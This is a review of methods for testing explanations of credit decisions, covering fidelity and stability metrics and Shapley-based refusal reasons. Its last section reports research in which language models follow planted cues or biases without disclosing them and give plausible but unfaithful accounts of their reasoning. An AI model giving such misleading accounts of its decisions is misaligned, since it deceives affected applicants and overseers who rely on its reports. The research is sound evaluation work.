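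The framework covers metrics that query a fixed model, so it excludes ROAR, which retrains the model. Each rewritten metric ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Shanklin and colleagues can therefore argue that the metrics disagree because they measure different things, not just because of measurement error.

They also prove that common metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders. In their example, a model with four inputs gives one case a score of 20. Removing each input alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. They compare three attributions. To measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they reduce each attribution to its two highest-ranked inputs.

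| Attributions | Listed inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First, second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second, third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third, fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different set of attributions scores best on each of the three metrics. The set with a perfect infidelity score ranks last on the other two. The model is not unusual, since adding an input never lowers its score.

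Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible causes of such disagreement. Researchers might have rival ideas of what fidelity is, measure the same thing with different amounts of error, or fill in an incomplete requirement in different ways. They favour the last, because an explanation doesn't specify exactly what it claims. For example, a list of two reasons could mean that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. Researchers can agree that the list should be accurate, but those two claims need different tests.

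### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

Shanklin and colleagues apply this framework to the refusal-letter procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed and the bank later tried to patent. The procedure selects the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved reference profile. The question is whether the purpose of a refusal letter justifies treating those factors as the principal reasons.

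They look for justification in the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. As explained earlier, all three support comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified. The bank's procedure allows this comparison, but the bank researchers' example uses a more favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each input. The argument therefore supports a version of the procedure that the researchers didn't demonstrate.

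The treatment of interactions is harder to justify. Shapley values divide a joint effect among the factors involved, which avoids counting it twice. This supports the bank's ranking if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the difference in score, but the rules don't define the term that way. They require a letter to disclose the principal reasons, but not how much each factor contributed, and they don't specify how to rank factors that act together.

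Refusal letters, however, should help people improve their applications and find errors in their records, and dividing joint effects can work against these purposes. It can push a factor off the list even when correcting that factor would help the applicant most, as in the earlier example of a misreported credit-use entry. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is also flawed, as noted earlier, so Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement rule. They conclude that a lender using Shapley values must explain why the reasons an applicant reads should depend on dividing joint effects.

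Their case study covers only the choice of comparisons. They leave the assessment and aggregation for later work and assume that no employee took part in the decision.

### Whether disagreement makes the metrics unusable

Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025), who judged that some fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also quote researchers who studied graph neural networks (models that make predictions about networks of connected items) and doubt whether fidelity is always "a sensible design goal".

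Shanklin and colleagues have the better argument where metrics test different claims. If either of two reasons was enough for a refusal and an explanation lists only one, sufficiency and comprehensiveness should disagree about that explanation. The listed reason is enough for the refusal, but removing it would not change the decision. This disagreement is not a reason to reject both metrics.

But their argument doesn't make any particular metric reliable. A lender can choose a claim that suits its letters and still test it on impossible records, or with a metric that misses most errors. Shanklin and colleagues accept that such measurement problems exist but treat them as a separate matter. Planting errors is the most direct way to find out how serious these problems are.

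This approach also lets a lender choose the metric that makes its letters look most accurate and justify the choice afterwards. To prevent this, the lender would have to record the claim, the comparisons and its reasons for choosing them before it saw any results.

How far a metric can support a pass mark depends on what the lender claims. If the lender says the listed reasons alone would have led to a refusal, it can fix a realistic reference person and then check the claim with one run of the model per letter. Disagreement among other metrics doesn't affect the result. But the lender can't use any metric to confirm that these were the principal reasons until it decides how to rank factors that act together, which credit law doesn't specify.

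## Stability

Stability is how little an explanation changes when a firm reruns the explanation method, alters the applicant's data slightly or retrains the model. Each of these cases needs its own test, because a change in the explanation means something different in each.

| What changes | What the firm measures | What different reasons can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random numbers inside the explanation method | Overlap between the lists from repeated runs | At least one run is inaccurate |
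| The applicant's data, slightly | How far the attributions move | The method is erratic, or the model really does treat the two records differently |
| The model | Overlap between the lists from equally accurate models | The models rely on different things, though each list may be faithful to its own model |

### Rerunning the method on the same applicant

Calculating an exact Shapley value directly requires switching the inputs in every possible order. The invented credit model has only six possible orders, but a model with 20 inputs has more than two quintillion. For models built from decision trees, a faster method gives the exact values. For many other models, the software samples some of the orders at random, so two runs on the same applicant can give different values.

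For the refused applicant with all three problems, debt leads missed payments by 0.50 in any order that puts missed payments first, and trails by 0.30 in any order that puts debt first. The two cases are equally likely, which makes debt's true lead 0.10. If a run samples n orders and K of them put missed payments first, the estimated lead is

(0.50K − 0.30(n − K)) / n = 0.80K/n − 0.30

The run therefore ranks missed payments as the top reason whenever K is less than 37.5% of n. The probability of this is 17% with 10 orders, where K must be 3 or fewer, and 0.6% with 100 orders, where K must be 37 or fewer.

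Ranking two features is much harder when their Shapley values are closer. If missed payments added 0.19 on their own instead of 0.10, their Shapley value would rise to 0.39, and debt would lead by only 0.01.

| Orders per run (illustration) | Wrong top reason, true lead 0.10 | Wrong top reason, true lead 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 38% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 38% |
| 1,000 | Almost never | 21% |
| 10,000 | Almost never | 0.6% |

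Debt's lead has a standard deviation of 0.40 from one order to the next, so the estimate from n orders has a standard error of 0.40/√n. With 100 orders that is 0.04, and a lead of 0.10 is 2.5 standard errors. To keep the same margin, the firm needs about

n = (2.5 × 0.40 / gap)²

A gap one-tenth the size therefore takes 100 times as many orders, and no fixed number of samples is enough for every case. The software should report a standard error with each gap. If a gap is still under 2.5 standard errors when the computing budget runs out, the firm should treat the two reasons as tied.

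A tie between the top reasons on the list does little harm if the letter gives both, unless the lender must rank them, as it must with the key factors behind a credit score. A tie between the last reason on the list and the first one left off matters more, because random numbers then determine which one the applicant sees. Including both is safer, since a US lender may not leave out a principal reason.

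Choosing the sampled orders well can help more than sampling more of them. If the program follows each order with its reverse, debt comes before missed payments in one order of each pair and after them in the other, so a single pair gives exactly 0.40 and 0.30. The result is exact only when no interaction involves more than two inputs.

To measure stability across reruns, a firm can compare the top k reasons from each pair of runs. Jaccard similarity is the number of reasons on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of four that share three reasons score 3/5, or 0.6. Rank-biased overlap also accounts for ranking and gives the top of the list the most weight. Both measures compare runs with each other, so they don't give an error rate. With 10 orders, 17% of runs get the top reason wrong, but 28% of pairs disagree on it, because either run can be the wrong one.

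A firm can make its reruns agree by fixing the random seed, the number that determines which orders the program samples. A fixed seed lets the firm reproduce a letter later, but it doesn't make the letter more accurate. With 10 orders, there is a 17% chance that the chosen seed ranks missed payments first, and every applicant with the same three problems would then get the same wrong top reason. The firm should test with several seeds even if it uses only one in production.

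### Measured differences between reruns

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on four datasets: two on credit, one on income and one on diabetes. In their example from German credit data, a neural network confidently predicts that an applicant is a bad risk. One run gives the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three inputs. Another gives three entirely different inputs: savings, checking account status and credit history.

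Each run drew a new set of 100 reference records to stand in for missing inputs, the number SHAP's official tutorials commonly use. The results therefore mostly reflect the choice of reference records, although the researchers could not fully control the other random step, which selects combinations of inputs. Disagreement between runs was widespread, even where the model was confident. The attributions often looked stable when judged by the distance between them, even though the top inputs changed. A lender that sends a short list of reasons should therefore measure how much the lists overlap across runs.

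Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the random reference records with a few cluster averages. The runs then agreed more closely, but the explanations could differ sharply from those based on the full training data. Using more reference records would be safer, and an earlier study they cite found that SHAP became more stable as the number rose from 100 to 1,000. However, this takes more computing time. Even with 100 records, one run over 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly 10 seconds per person, and five runs take five times as long.

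The choice of reference matters even without random sampling. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares simulated refused applicants with approved applicants from a band of scores. When the researchers used only the people in that band whom the model's decision trees treated most like the refused applicant, the leading group of reasons changed for 32% of applicants. The most common switch, for 11%, was from past delinquency to revolving credit. Because the data were simulated, the researchers could also explain the true model behind them. Changing the reference affected the attributions more than switching between the true model and the fitted one. A stability test that holds the reference fixed would miss this effect.

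### Changing the applicant's data slightly

Two applicants with almost identical records would normally expect similar reasons. Researchers have proposed several measures of whether they get them. In the formulas below, φ(x) is the list of attributions for applicant x, x′ is a similar record, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a difference, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Lower values mean greater stability.

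| Measure | Formula, taking the largest value over nearby records x′ |
|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ |
| Maximum sensitivity | ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ |
| Relative input stability | Percentage change in φ / percentage change in x |
| Relative output stability | Percentage change in φ / change in the model's log-odds |

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) proposed the local Lipschitz estimate, which divides the change in attributions by the distance between the records, so the same change counts for more when the records are closer. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) dropped the division and reported the largest change within a fixed radius, which is finite as long as the attributions are.

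Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, objected that the local Lipschitz estimate doesn't account for the model's behavior. If the model treats two similar records differently, their explanations should differ too. Relative output stability therefore divides the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output. A third version divides by the change in a neural network's internal values, which a lender usually can't see in a vendor's model. All three versions compare only records that receive the same decision.

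The table shows what happens to the refused applicant's Shapley values when one of her inputs changes.

| Change (illustration) | New risk | Shapley values: debt, missed payments, history | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.05 | – |
| Long history | 0.80 | 0.40, 0.30, 0 | 0.05 |
| No missed payments | 0.35 | 0.20, 0, 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Low debt | 0.25 | 0, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.45 |

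Each altered record differs from hers in one input, a distance of 1, so the local Lipschitz estimate and the maximum sensitivity are both 0.45. The attributions are exact and move because her risk falls by 0.60, although these scores make them look unstable. If the tester compares only records with the same decision, only the record with the longer history remains, and the attributions move by 0.05. The relative measures would still exaggerate this small change, because history's attribution falls from 0.05 to 0, a 100% change.

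The invented model also shows why small random changes work poorly on credit data. An applicant either has missed payments or doesn't, so a record with 0.03 of a missed payment is meaningless. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare real people with similar records. A lender can do the same, though some unusual applicants will have no close match.

A maximum estimated from a sample can also miss the worst case. Pereira and colleagues estimated maximum sensitivity from 20 altered copies of each record. If 5% of nearby records would produce a very different explanation, 20 random copies will include none of them 36% of the time.

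Tests on tabular data have often found explanations to be unstable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied LIME and SHAP to random forests and found pairs of nearly identical records with considerably different explanations. Agarwal and colleagues tested explanation methods on datasets of German credit records, criminal defendants and census incomes, making 50 slightly altered copies of 100 people's records in each dataset. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages a neural network's gradients over noisy copies of a record, outperformed the others by 12.7% on average. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes a study by Pawlicki in which SHAP's stability varied between datasets, so a lender needs to test stability on its own applicants' data.

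### Stability cannot replace fidelity

The easiest way to get a perfect stability score is to give everyone the same explanation. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation minimises maximum sensitivity, regardless of its content. If a lender told every refused applicant "your debt is too high", its explanations would pass any rerun, small-change or retraining test, even if some applicants had no debt.

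Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that there is no ideal score. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) treats very high and very low local Lipschitz values as undesirable. A very high value means the explanation overreacts to small changes in the applicant's data, while a very low one means it barely responds to the data.

Choosing the most stable explanation method can also mean rejecting the most accurate one. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and another method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough to supply the correct attributions. LIME was the least stable but came closest to the correct attributions on two measures of similarity.

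Greater stability doesn't always reduce fidelity, however. Yeh and colleagues averaged explanations over noisy copies of images of handwritten digits. For one gradient method, maximum sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23, and infidelity fell from 4.12 to 1.84. The averaging removed erratic variation in the explanations that wasn't present in the model. Their proof that smoothing can improve both measures requires the explanation to vary much more than the model does. Where the model's output changes sharply, averaging could blur a real difference between applicants.

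Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should ever be more stable than its model. They think a developer looking for faults needs to see everything that influenced the output, including anything erratic. Someone trying to understand the underlying subject, such as why people default, may be better off seeing only the stable influences. An applicant who receives a refusal letter is closer to the developer's position, because she is entitled to know the factors that counted against her, even if the model used them erratically.

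### Certified stability

The best-developed certificates for stability are mathematical guarantees that the model's decision, rather than the explanation, stays the same. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) keep the inputs that an explanation lists as reasons and set every other input to 0. They call the list stable if the decision stays the same whichever other inputs the tester then restores.

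In the invented model, the list of debt and missed payments is stable because those two inputs alone lead to a refusal, and restoring the short history doesn't change that. The list of debt and short history is unstable because those two alone lead to an approval, and restoring the missed payments changes it to a refusal. A stable list resembles the formal sufficient reasons described earlier, except that the inputs outside the list can only be 0 or the applicant's own values.

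Checking every combination is impractical for a large model, so Xue and colleagues change the model. Their smoothed model averages the original's scores over copies of the record in which each input survives with probability λ and otherwise becomes 0. This limits how far one input can move the result. The decision is then certain to survive the return of any r inputs, where

r = (p₁ − p₂) / 2λ

Here p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed model's probabilities for its two most likely decisions when only the listed inputs are present. Their difference can't exceed 1, so the guarantee can cover adding back one input only if λ is 0.5 or less. With λ at 0.25, it covers adding back at most two. If a model has 44 inputs and the explanation lists four as reasons, the guarantee covers at most two of the 40 unlisted inputs.

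The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, so a lender would have to use that model for its decisions. In the researchers' main set-up, each prediction takes 64 runs of the original model, and accuracy falls as smoothing increases. In the invented model, if λ is 0.5 and inputs drop out independently, debt and missed payments are both kept in only a quarter of the copies, so their interaction adds 0.10 instead of 0.40. The refused applicant's risk falls from 0.85 to 0.375, and she would be approved at the same cut-off.

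Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid replacing the model. They estimate the share of possible additions, up to r inputs, that leave the decision unchanged. The tester picks additions at random and runs the model on each. To get within ε of the true share with confidence 1 − δ, she needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For an error of at most five percentage points at 95% confidence, that is 738 runs per explanation, and for one point it is 18,445. If she only needs evidence that changes are rare, 299 runs without a single change show, at 95% confidence, that at most 1% of additions would change the decision. The formulas don't depend on the number of inputs or the type of model, so the method would work on the tree-based models common in lending.

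A bad explanation can still have a high stability score. For example, an explanation for the refused applicant might list only "short history". That input alone gives a risk of 0.15, which is an approval. Adding debt gives 0.35, and adding missed payments instead gives 0.25. Both are still approvals, so the list is perfectly stable for additions of one input, even though the lender refused her. A firm using this measure must also check that the listed reasons alone reproduce the actual decision, which Xue and colleagues call consistency.

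Both teams tested their methods only on images and text, where setting an input to 0 hides a word or part of a picture. In credit data, the certificate would depend on how the lender coded its inputs, as a perturbation test with a reference value of 0 does.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME, the attributions can change by at most G/(2σ) for each unit of change in the input, where G is the model's steepest slope and σ is the width of the random noise. More noise gives a stronger guarantee but a less local explanation. The bound doesn't cover tree-based models, because their scores jump at each split and so have no steepest slope. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) similarly finds that models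 whose predictions vary smoothly tend to have more stable explanations.

### Different reasons from equally accurate models

A lender that retrains its model may get the same decisions for different reasons. Suppose it replaces the invented model with a linear one:

Risk = 0.10 + 0.25D + 0.30M + 0.05H

With the cut-off still at 0.50, both models make the same decision for all eight combinations of inputs, so they are equally accurate on any set of applicants.

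| Refused applicant (illustration) | Original model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Debt | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Missed payments | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Short history | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Top reason | Debt | Missed payments |

Each explanation accurately describes its own model, so requiring the two to agree would not test fidelity. The counterfactuals do agree, because they depend only on the decisions. Both models would have approved her if she had had either low debt or no missed payments.

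*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP values of models that gave identical predictions, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5. Explanations mostly agreed for models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models. Thackshanaramana attributes this difference to feature interactions, which trees can represent but linear models can't, and argues that more data won't remove it.

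The invented example supports that mechanism, but the study's headline figure is harder to interpret, because a correlation over all inputs can be low when unimportant inputs swap places, even if the top few stay the same. In one experiment, models of the same type trained on the same data had a correlation of exactly 1.000, with no variation, so it is unclear how different those models were. Thackshanaramana also argues that applicants would need to make different changes under different models. This can happen on real data, where two models may agree on every record in the dataset but disagree about the record an applicant would have after improving her finances.

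Retraining can change the reasons given for a decision even when the type of model stays the same. Hwang and colleagues compared the effect of retraining with different random seeds to the effect of rerunning SHAP on a fixed model. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the smaller datasets, while rerunning SHAP caused more on the larger ones. A lender with a large dataset may therefore gain more from improving SHAP's sampling than from making its model more stable.

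The decisions may change too. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) trained neural networks with different sources of randomness and kept those whose performance was within a set tolerance. Its measure of conflicting predictions among these models reached about 50%. A lender comparing reasons across models should therefore separate applicants who get the same decision from those who don't, because a refused applicant whom a new model would approve has more to complain about than a change of reasons.

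Some differences in reasons also matter legally. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes an earlier study of two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for every applicant. Gender influenced one, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. An accuracy test can't distinguish them, but a faithful explanation could.

Laberge and colleagues (2023) propose handling such disagreement by combining explanations from many good models and keeping only the rankings they share. This could help a researcher studying why people default. But in a refusal letter, it would produce reasons that depend partly on models the lender never used, and could omit a factor that was decisive in the model it did use. US credit law requires lenders to state the factors they actually scored, so the letter has to be based on the deployed model.

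A lender can also manipulate the reasons it gives through its choice of model. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) shows that people can search among equally accurate models for one that suits them, and uses such a search on wildfire data to reverse the reported effect of climate change. The paper is about models' predictions, but a lender could use the same search to find a model whose top reasons look harmless. Every letter would then be faithful and stable, and an auditor would see the choice only if the lender had kept a record of the models it rejected.

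## Explanations that language models give of their own decisions

SHAP and LIME explain a model's decision by running the model on altered inputs. When a language model decides a case, a firm can instead ask it for its reasons. The model writes them as a second output, one word or part of a word at a time, as it writes any other text. This process doesn't measure which inputs changed the decision, so the reasons can be well written but false.

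*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two faults in explanations. An incomplete explanation omits a factor that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites a factor that did not influence it. US credit law prohibits both faults in letters refusing credit.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) proposes "Explanatory AI", which would tell people why a recommendation makes sense rather than how the algorithm reached it. A nurse deciding whether to accept a change of dosage may well need the medical reasoning more than a list of SHAP values. But a refused loan applicant wants to know why the lender refused her, and a sensible case for refusal doesn't tell her that if the model relied on something else.

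### Reasons written before and after the answer

A language model's stated reasoning can influence its answer only if it comes before the answer, as a chain of thought does. The model then generates the answer from text that includes the reasoning. Even so, the reasoning may not influence the answer, because the model may already favour one and produce reasoning that leads to it.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that reasoning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote before answering was not a substantially better guide to the models' behaviour than justifications written afterwards, although they had expected it to be.

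Newer reasoning models write a long working text, often called thinking tokens, before a shorter visible answer, and the two can differ. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 such models misleading hints and collected 10,506 cases in which a model followed one. Someone reading only the visible answers would have missed more than half of the hints' influence. In 11.8% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in neither text. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an extreme example, GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned hints in 93% of its working texts and in none of its answers. Those figures come from keyword matching, so they are only rough estimates of the gap.

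A firm therefore has to specify which text it is testing. An applicant receives the letter, so an omission there misleads her even if the working text mentions the missing factor. The firm's reviewers can still compare the letter with the working text.

### Inserting a cue that changes the answer

The best-known test plants an influence and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023, when they found that cues in a prompt could shift a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that reasoning models also often failed to mention cues they had used. The test has four steps:

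1. Run the model on a set of cases and record how often it gives a particular wrong answer.
2. Add a cue that points to that answer and run the cases again.
3. Keep the cases in which the model now gives the cued answer.
4. Count how many of their explanations fail to mention the cue.

A lender could add a line to each test file stating that a colleague expects a refusal. As an illustration, suppose that out of 200 applicants who should pass, the model refuses 10 without the line and 60 with it, and that 36 of the 60 explanations don't mention the line. The follow rate, which is the share of applicants refused when the line is present, is 30%, and 60% of those refusals come with explanations that omit the line. Refusals that don't mention the line therefore make up 18% of all cases, which is 13 percentage points more than the 5% the model refuses without the line.

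In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) ran this test on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only hard science questions that each model could usually answer, because a model may be more likely to take a hint when it doesn't know the answer. The simple cue was a wrong answer in a tag near the question. A complex cue gave a rule that the model had to work through to find the wrong answer.

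All eleven models followed the simple cue more often than chance. The rate at which they followed it without mentioning it exceeded the baseline by 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B and by 38 points for GPT-5.5. With complex cues, this rate fell close to the baseline for most models. Opus 4.8 still followed complex cues often, but it almost always disclosed them in its reasoning.

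Models that followed the cue less often were not necessarily more open about it in their explanations. Gemini 3 Flash followed the simple cue most often but ranked in the middle for omitting it from its explanations, while GPT-5.5 omitted it most often but followed it only moderately often. A firm that reports one combined figure can't tell whether its model resists improper influences or merely fails to mention them.

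*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the test is becoming obsolete because better models will stop being swayed by planted cues, leaving nothing to measure. Dhoot and colleagues' results show that this hasn't happened yet, though some models are now swayed so rarely that there is very little to measure. Even a good result would cover only the cues the firm thought to plant.

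### Whether an omitted cue makes the reasoning idle

An explanation that omits a cue may still accurately describe other reasoning that contributed to the decision. For example, a model could add up an applicant's debts correctly, find that the case is borderline, and then decide it according to what a colleague expects. Its explanation would correctly report the arithmetic, which was necessary to the decision, and omit only the colleague's influence. The cue test therefore shows that the explanation is incomplete, but not that the rest of it is inaccurate.

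Other tests can show whether the reasoning affected the answer. A tester can cut the reasoning short or corrupt it and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that it often stayed the same. Dhoot and colleagues compare how accurately a model works out a cue with and without written reasoning. Most of the models they tested needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but the steps raised Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points.

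This distinction is the basis for a more hopeful view of written reasoning. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that if a model can't do a calculation without writing it down, anyone reading the reasoning will see it. When cues were complex, models almost never followed them without mentioning them, which supports this argument. However, the experiment doesn't show whether a model failed to decode the cue or became less inclined to follow it after reasoning about it.

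The argument is a good reason not to dismiss the whole explanation, but it offers a lender little protection. An applicant's age, name or college is more like the simple cue, since a model can react to it without any calculation. If such a factor changed the decision, it is wrong to omit it from the letter, however much the stated reasons also contributed.

### Changing one concept at a time

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests the influence of facts already in the case, rather than cues that a firm invents and plants. In its example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job, a man of 54 or a woman of 26. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited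 age, skills and traits but never sex.

The full method turns this comparison into a score:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in the case, such as age, sex and skills, and suggests other plausible values for each.
2. It rewrites the case with one concept changed or removed and the rest intact.
3. The tester runs the model under test several times on each version, because its answers vary.
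4. The causal effect of a concept is how far the distribution of answers moves, averaged over the alternative values.
5. The implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence.
6. Faithfulness is the correlation between the causal and implied effects across concepts.

The distance in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over answers of p′ × ln(p′/p). Here p is an answer's original probability and p′ is its probability after the change. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities don't change. For the swap above, it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42, although the concept's implied effect is 0.

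Matton and colleagues fit one statistical model to the whole dataset instead of using these raw figures. They assume that similar concepts have effects of similar size, which reduces the number of runs each case needs. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now dated. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the explanations omitted the influence of both bias and safety measures. On medical questions, they were misleading about which evidence had mattered.

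The correlation alone is a poor pass mark. Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide loan applications and measures each concept's effect by how much the refusal rate falls when the concept no longer counts against the applicant.

| Concept (illustration) | Fall in refusal rate | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 60 points | 95% |
| High debt | 50 points | 90% |
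| College | 20 points | 0% |
| Short history | 5 points | 10% |
| Job title | 5 points | 10% |
| Address | 0 points | 0% |

The correlation is 0.95, although no explanation mentions the college. Adding more harmless concepts to the test wouldn't reveal the omission. A lender should check each concept separately and set an effect size above which the explanations must mention the concept. Matton and colleagues also emphasize patterns in individual concepts, because a low overall score makes users distrust everything, whereas users can learn what to avoid from a specific finding.

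Changing one concept at a time, like removing one input at a time, can miss interactions. The rewritten cases can also be unrealistic. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to breast-cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patient records.

### Predicting the model's other answers

If an explanation describes how a model decides, a reader should be able to predict what the model will do with a slightly different case. Chen and colleagues call this counterfactual simulatability. For example, if a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too.

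Chen and colleagues used language models to generate altered questions that each explanation seemed to cover. People used the explanation to infer the model's answers, skipping questions it didn't settle. Precision is the share of inferred answers that match the model's real ones, and generality measures how varied the questions are. A firm needs both measures because an explanation can be precise but cover almost nothing.

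Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions. As a check, the researchers made the models justify answers they hadn't chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure detects bad explanations. Precision did not correlate with how factual and coherent people found an explanation.

A figure of 80% is hard to judge alone, because a reader might often guess correctly without an explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore had five language models predict each answer twice, with and without the explanation, and calculated

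gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 75% to 82% removes 28% of the errors. The altered cases were real records that differed from the original in at most two features, so none described a person who could not exist. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The topics included heart disease, diabetes, staff turnover, income and bank marketing, but not loan refusals.

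Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of them were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the altered case wrong. Because this share depends on the predictors and the altered cases, it isn't the failure rate a lender needs, but it is too high to ignore. On income predictions, explanations misled more often when the altered record had a different education level or occupation, while changes in sex, race or age made no difference.

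Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used human readers as well as language models as predictors. Mayne and colleagues describe their results as positive too.

These gains don't show that the models have much insight into themselves. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

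| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The researchers stress that a model's own explanations always did better than an outside model's, and they interpret this as self-knowledge. The advantage is real but small. An outside model that saw only the case and the answer achieved 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the gain comes from a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer. This fits the view in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection.

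Randomness also limits the score. Even someone who knew a model's most likely answer to every case would sometimes predict wrongly, because the model doesn't always give that answer. For two models, Mayne and colleagues estimated that knowing these answers would produce gains of 78% and 91%, compared with the 36% and 35% they measured. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the explanations or the predictors' use of them.

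### True reasons that leave the person refused

An applicant who acts on an explanation is relying on it to predict how her next, changed application will be decided. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested whether such predictions hold when language models explain decisions made by fixed rules, including US rules on food aid, public housing and student aid. Because the rules made the decisions, not the language models, the correct reasons were known exactly.

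In one case, a family had assets above the limit for public housing and also owned a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualified the family, but the model Gemma-4-12B cited only the assets. Although its explanation was true, if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models. When a request failed for several reasons, checking whether the cited reason was correct did no better than chance at identifying explanations that would help the person. Of the explanations that fully covered at least one true reason, 37% would still have left the person with a refusal. A language model judge passed nearly every explanation when asked whether the reasons were correct, but a strong judge did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

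The strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave explanations that could reverse the decision in 92% to 99% of these cases. Results were worse for cases with four or more independent reasons. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped all the open models that had room to improve. A firm can add that request to its prompt at almost no cost. If fixed rules determine the decision, the firm can also run them to check the result.

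### Stated confidence and explanation fidelity

Some systems return a probability with each decision, and a firm might hope to check explanations only for decisions with a low probability. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) tested whether the probabilities could be used this way. The audit covers typed decision models, which take a text, a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. They include Laya, whose weights are public, and Jev, which is available only through a vendor's interface. The models had to identify what a user wanted, such as a calendar reminder, from a short request.

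Confidence was a useful guide to whether an answer was right, since a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 80% to 96% of the time. To test fidelity, Brom ranked the words in each request by removing each one alone and scored each ranking by its deletion area. The rankings beat random order on average, but confidence barely indicated which ones were good. The correlation between confidence and deletion area was −0.38 for one version of Laya and +0.25 for the same version after further training.

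Laya classified a question about the time difference between California and New York with a probability of 0.997, and nearly all of that probability depended on one word. It classified a request for calendar notifications with a probability of 0.9999, but removing any single word left the decision unchanged because several words supplied the same evidence. Although both probabilities were close to 1, ranking words by the effect of removing each one explained only the first decision.

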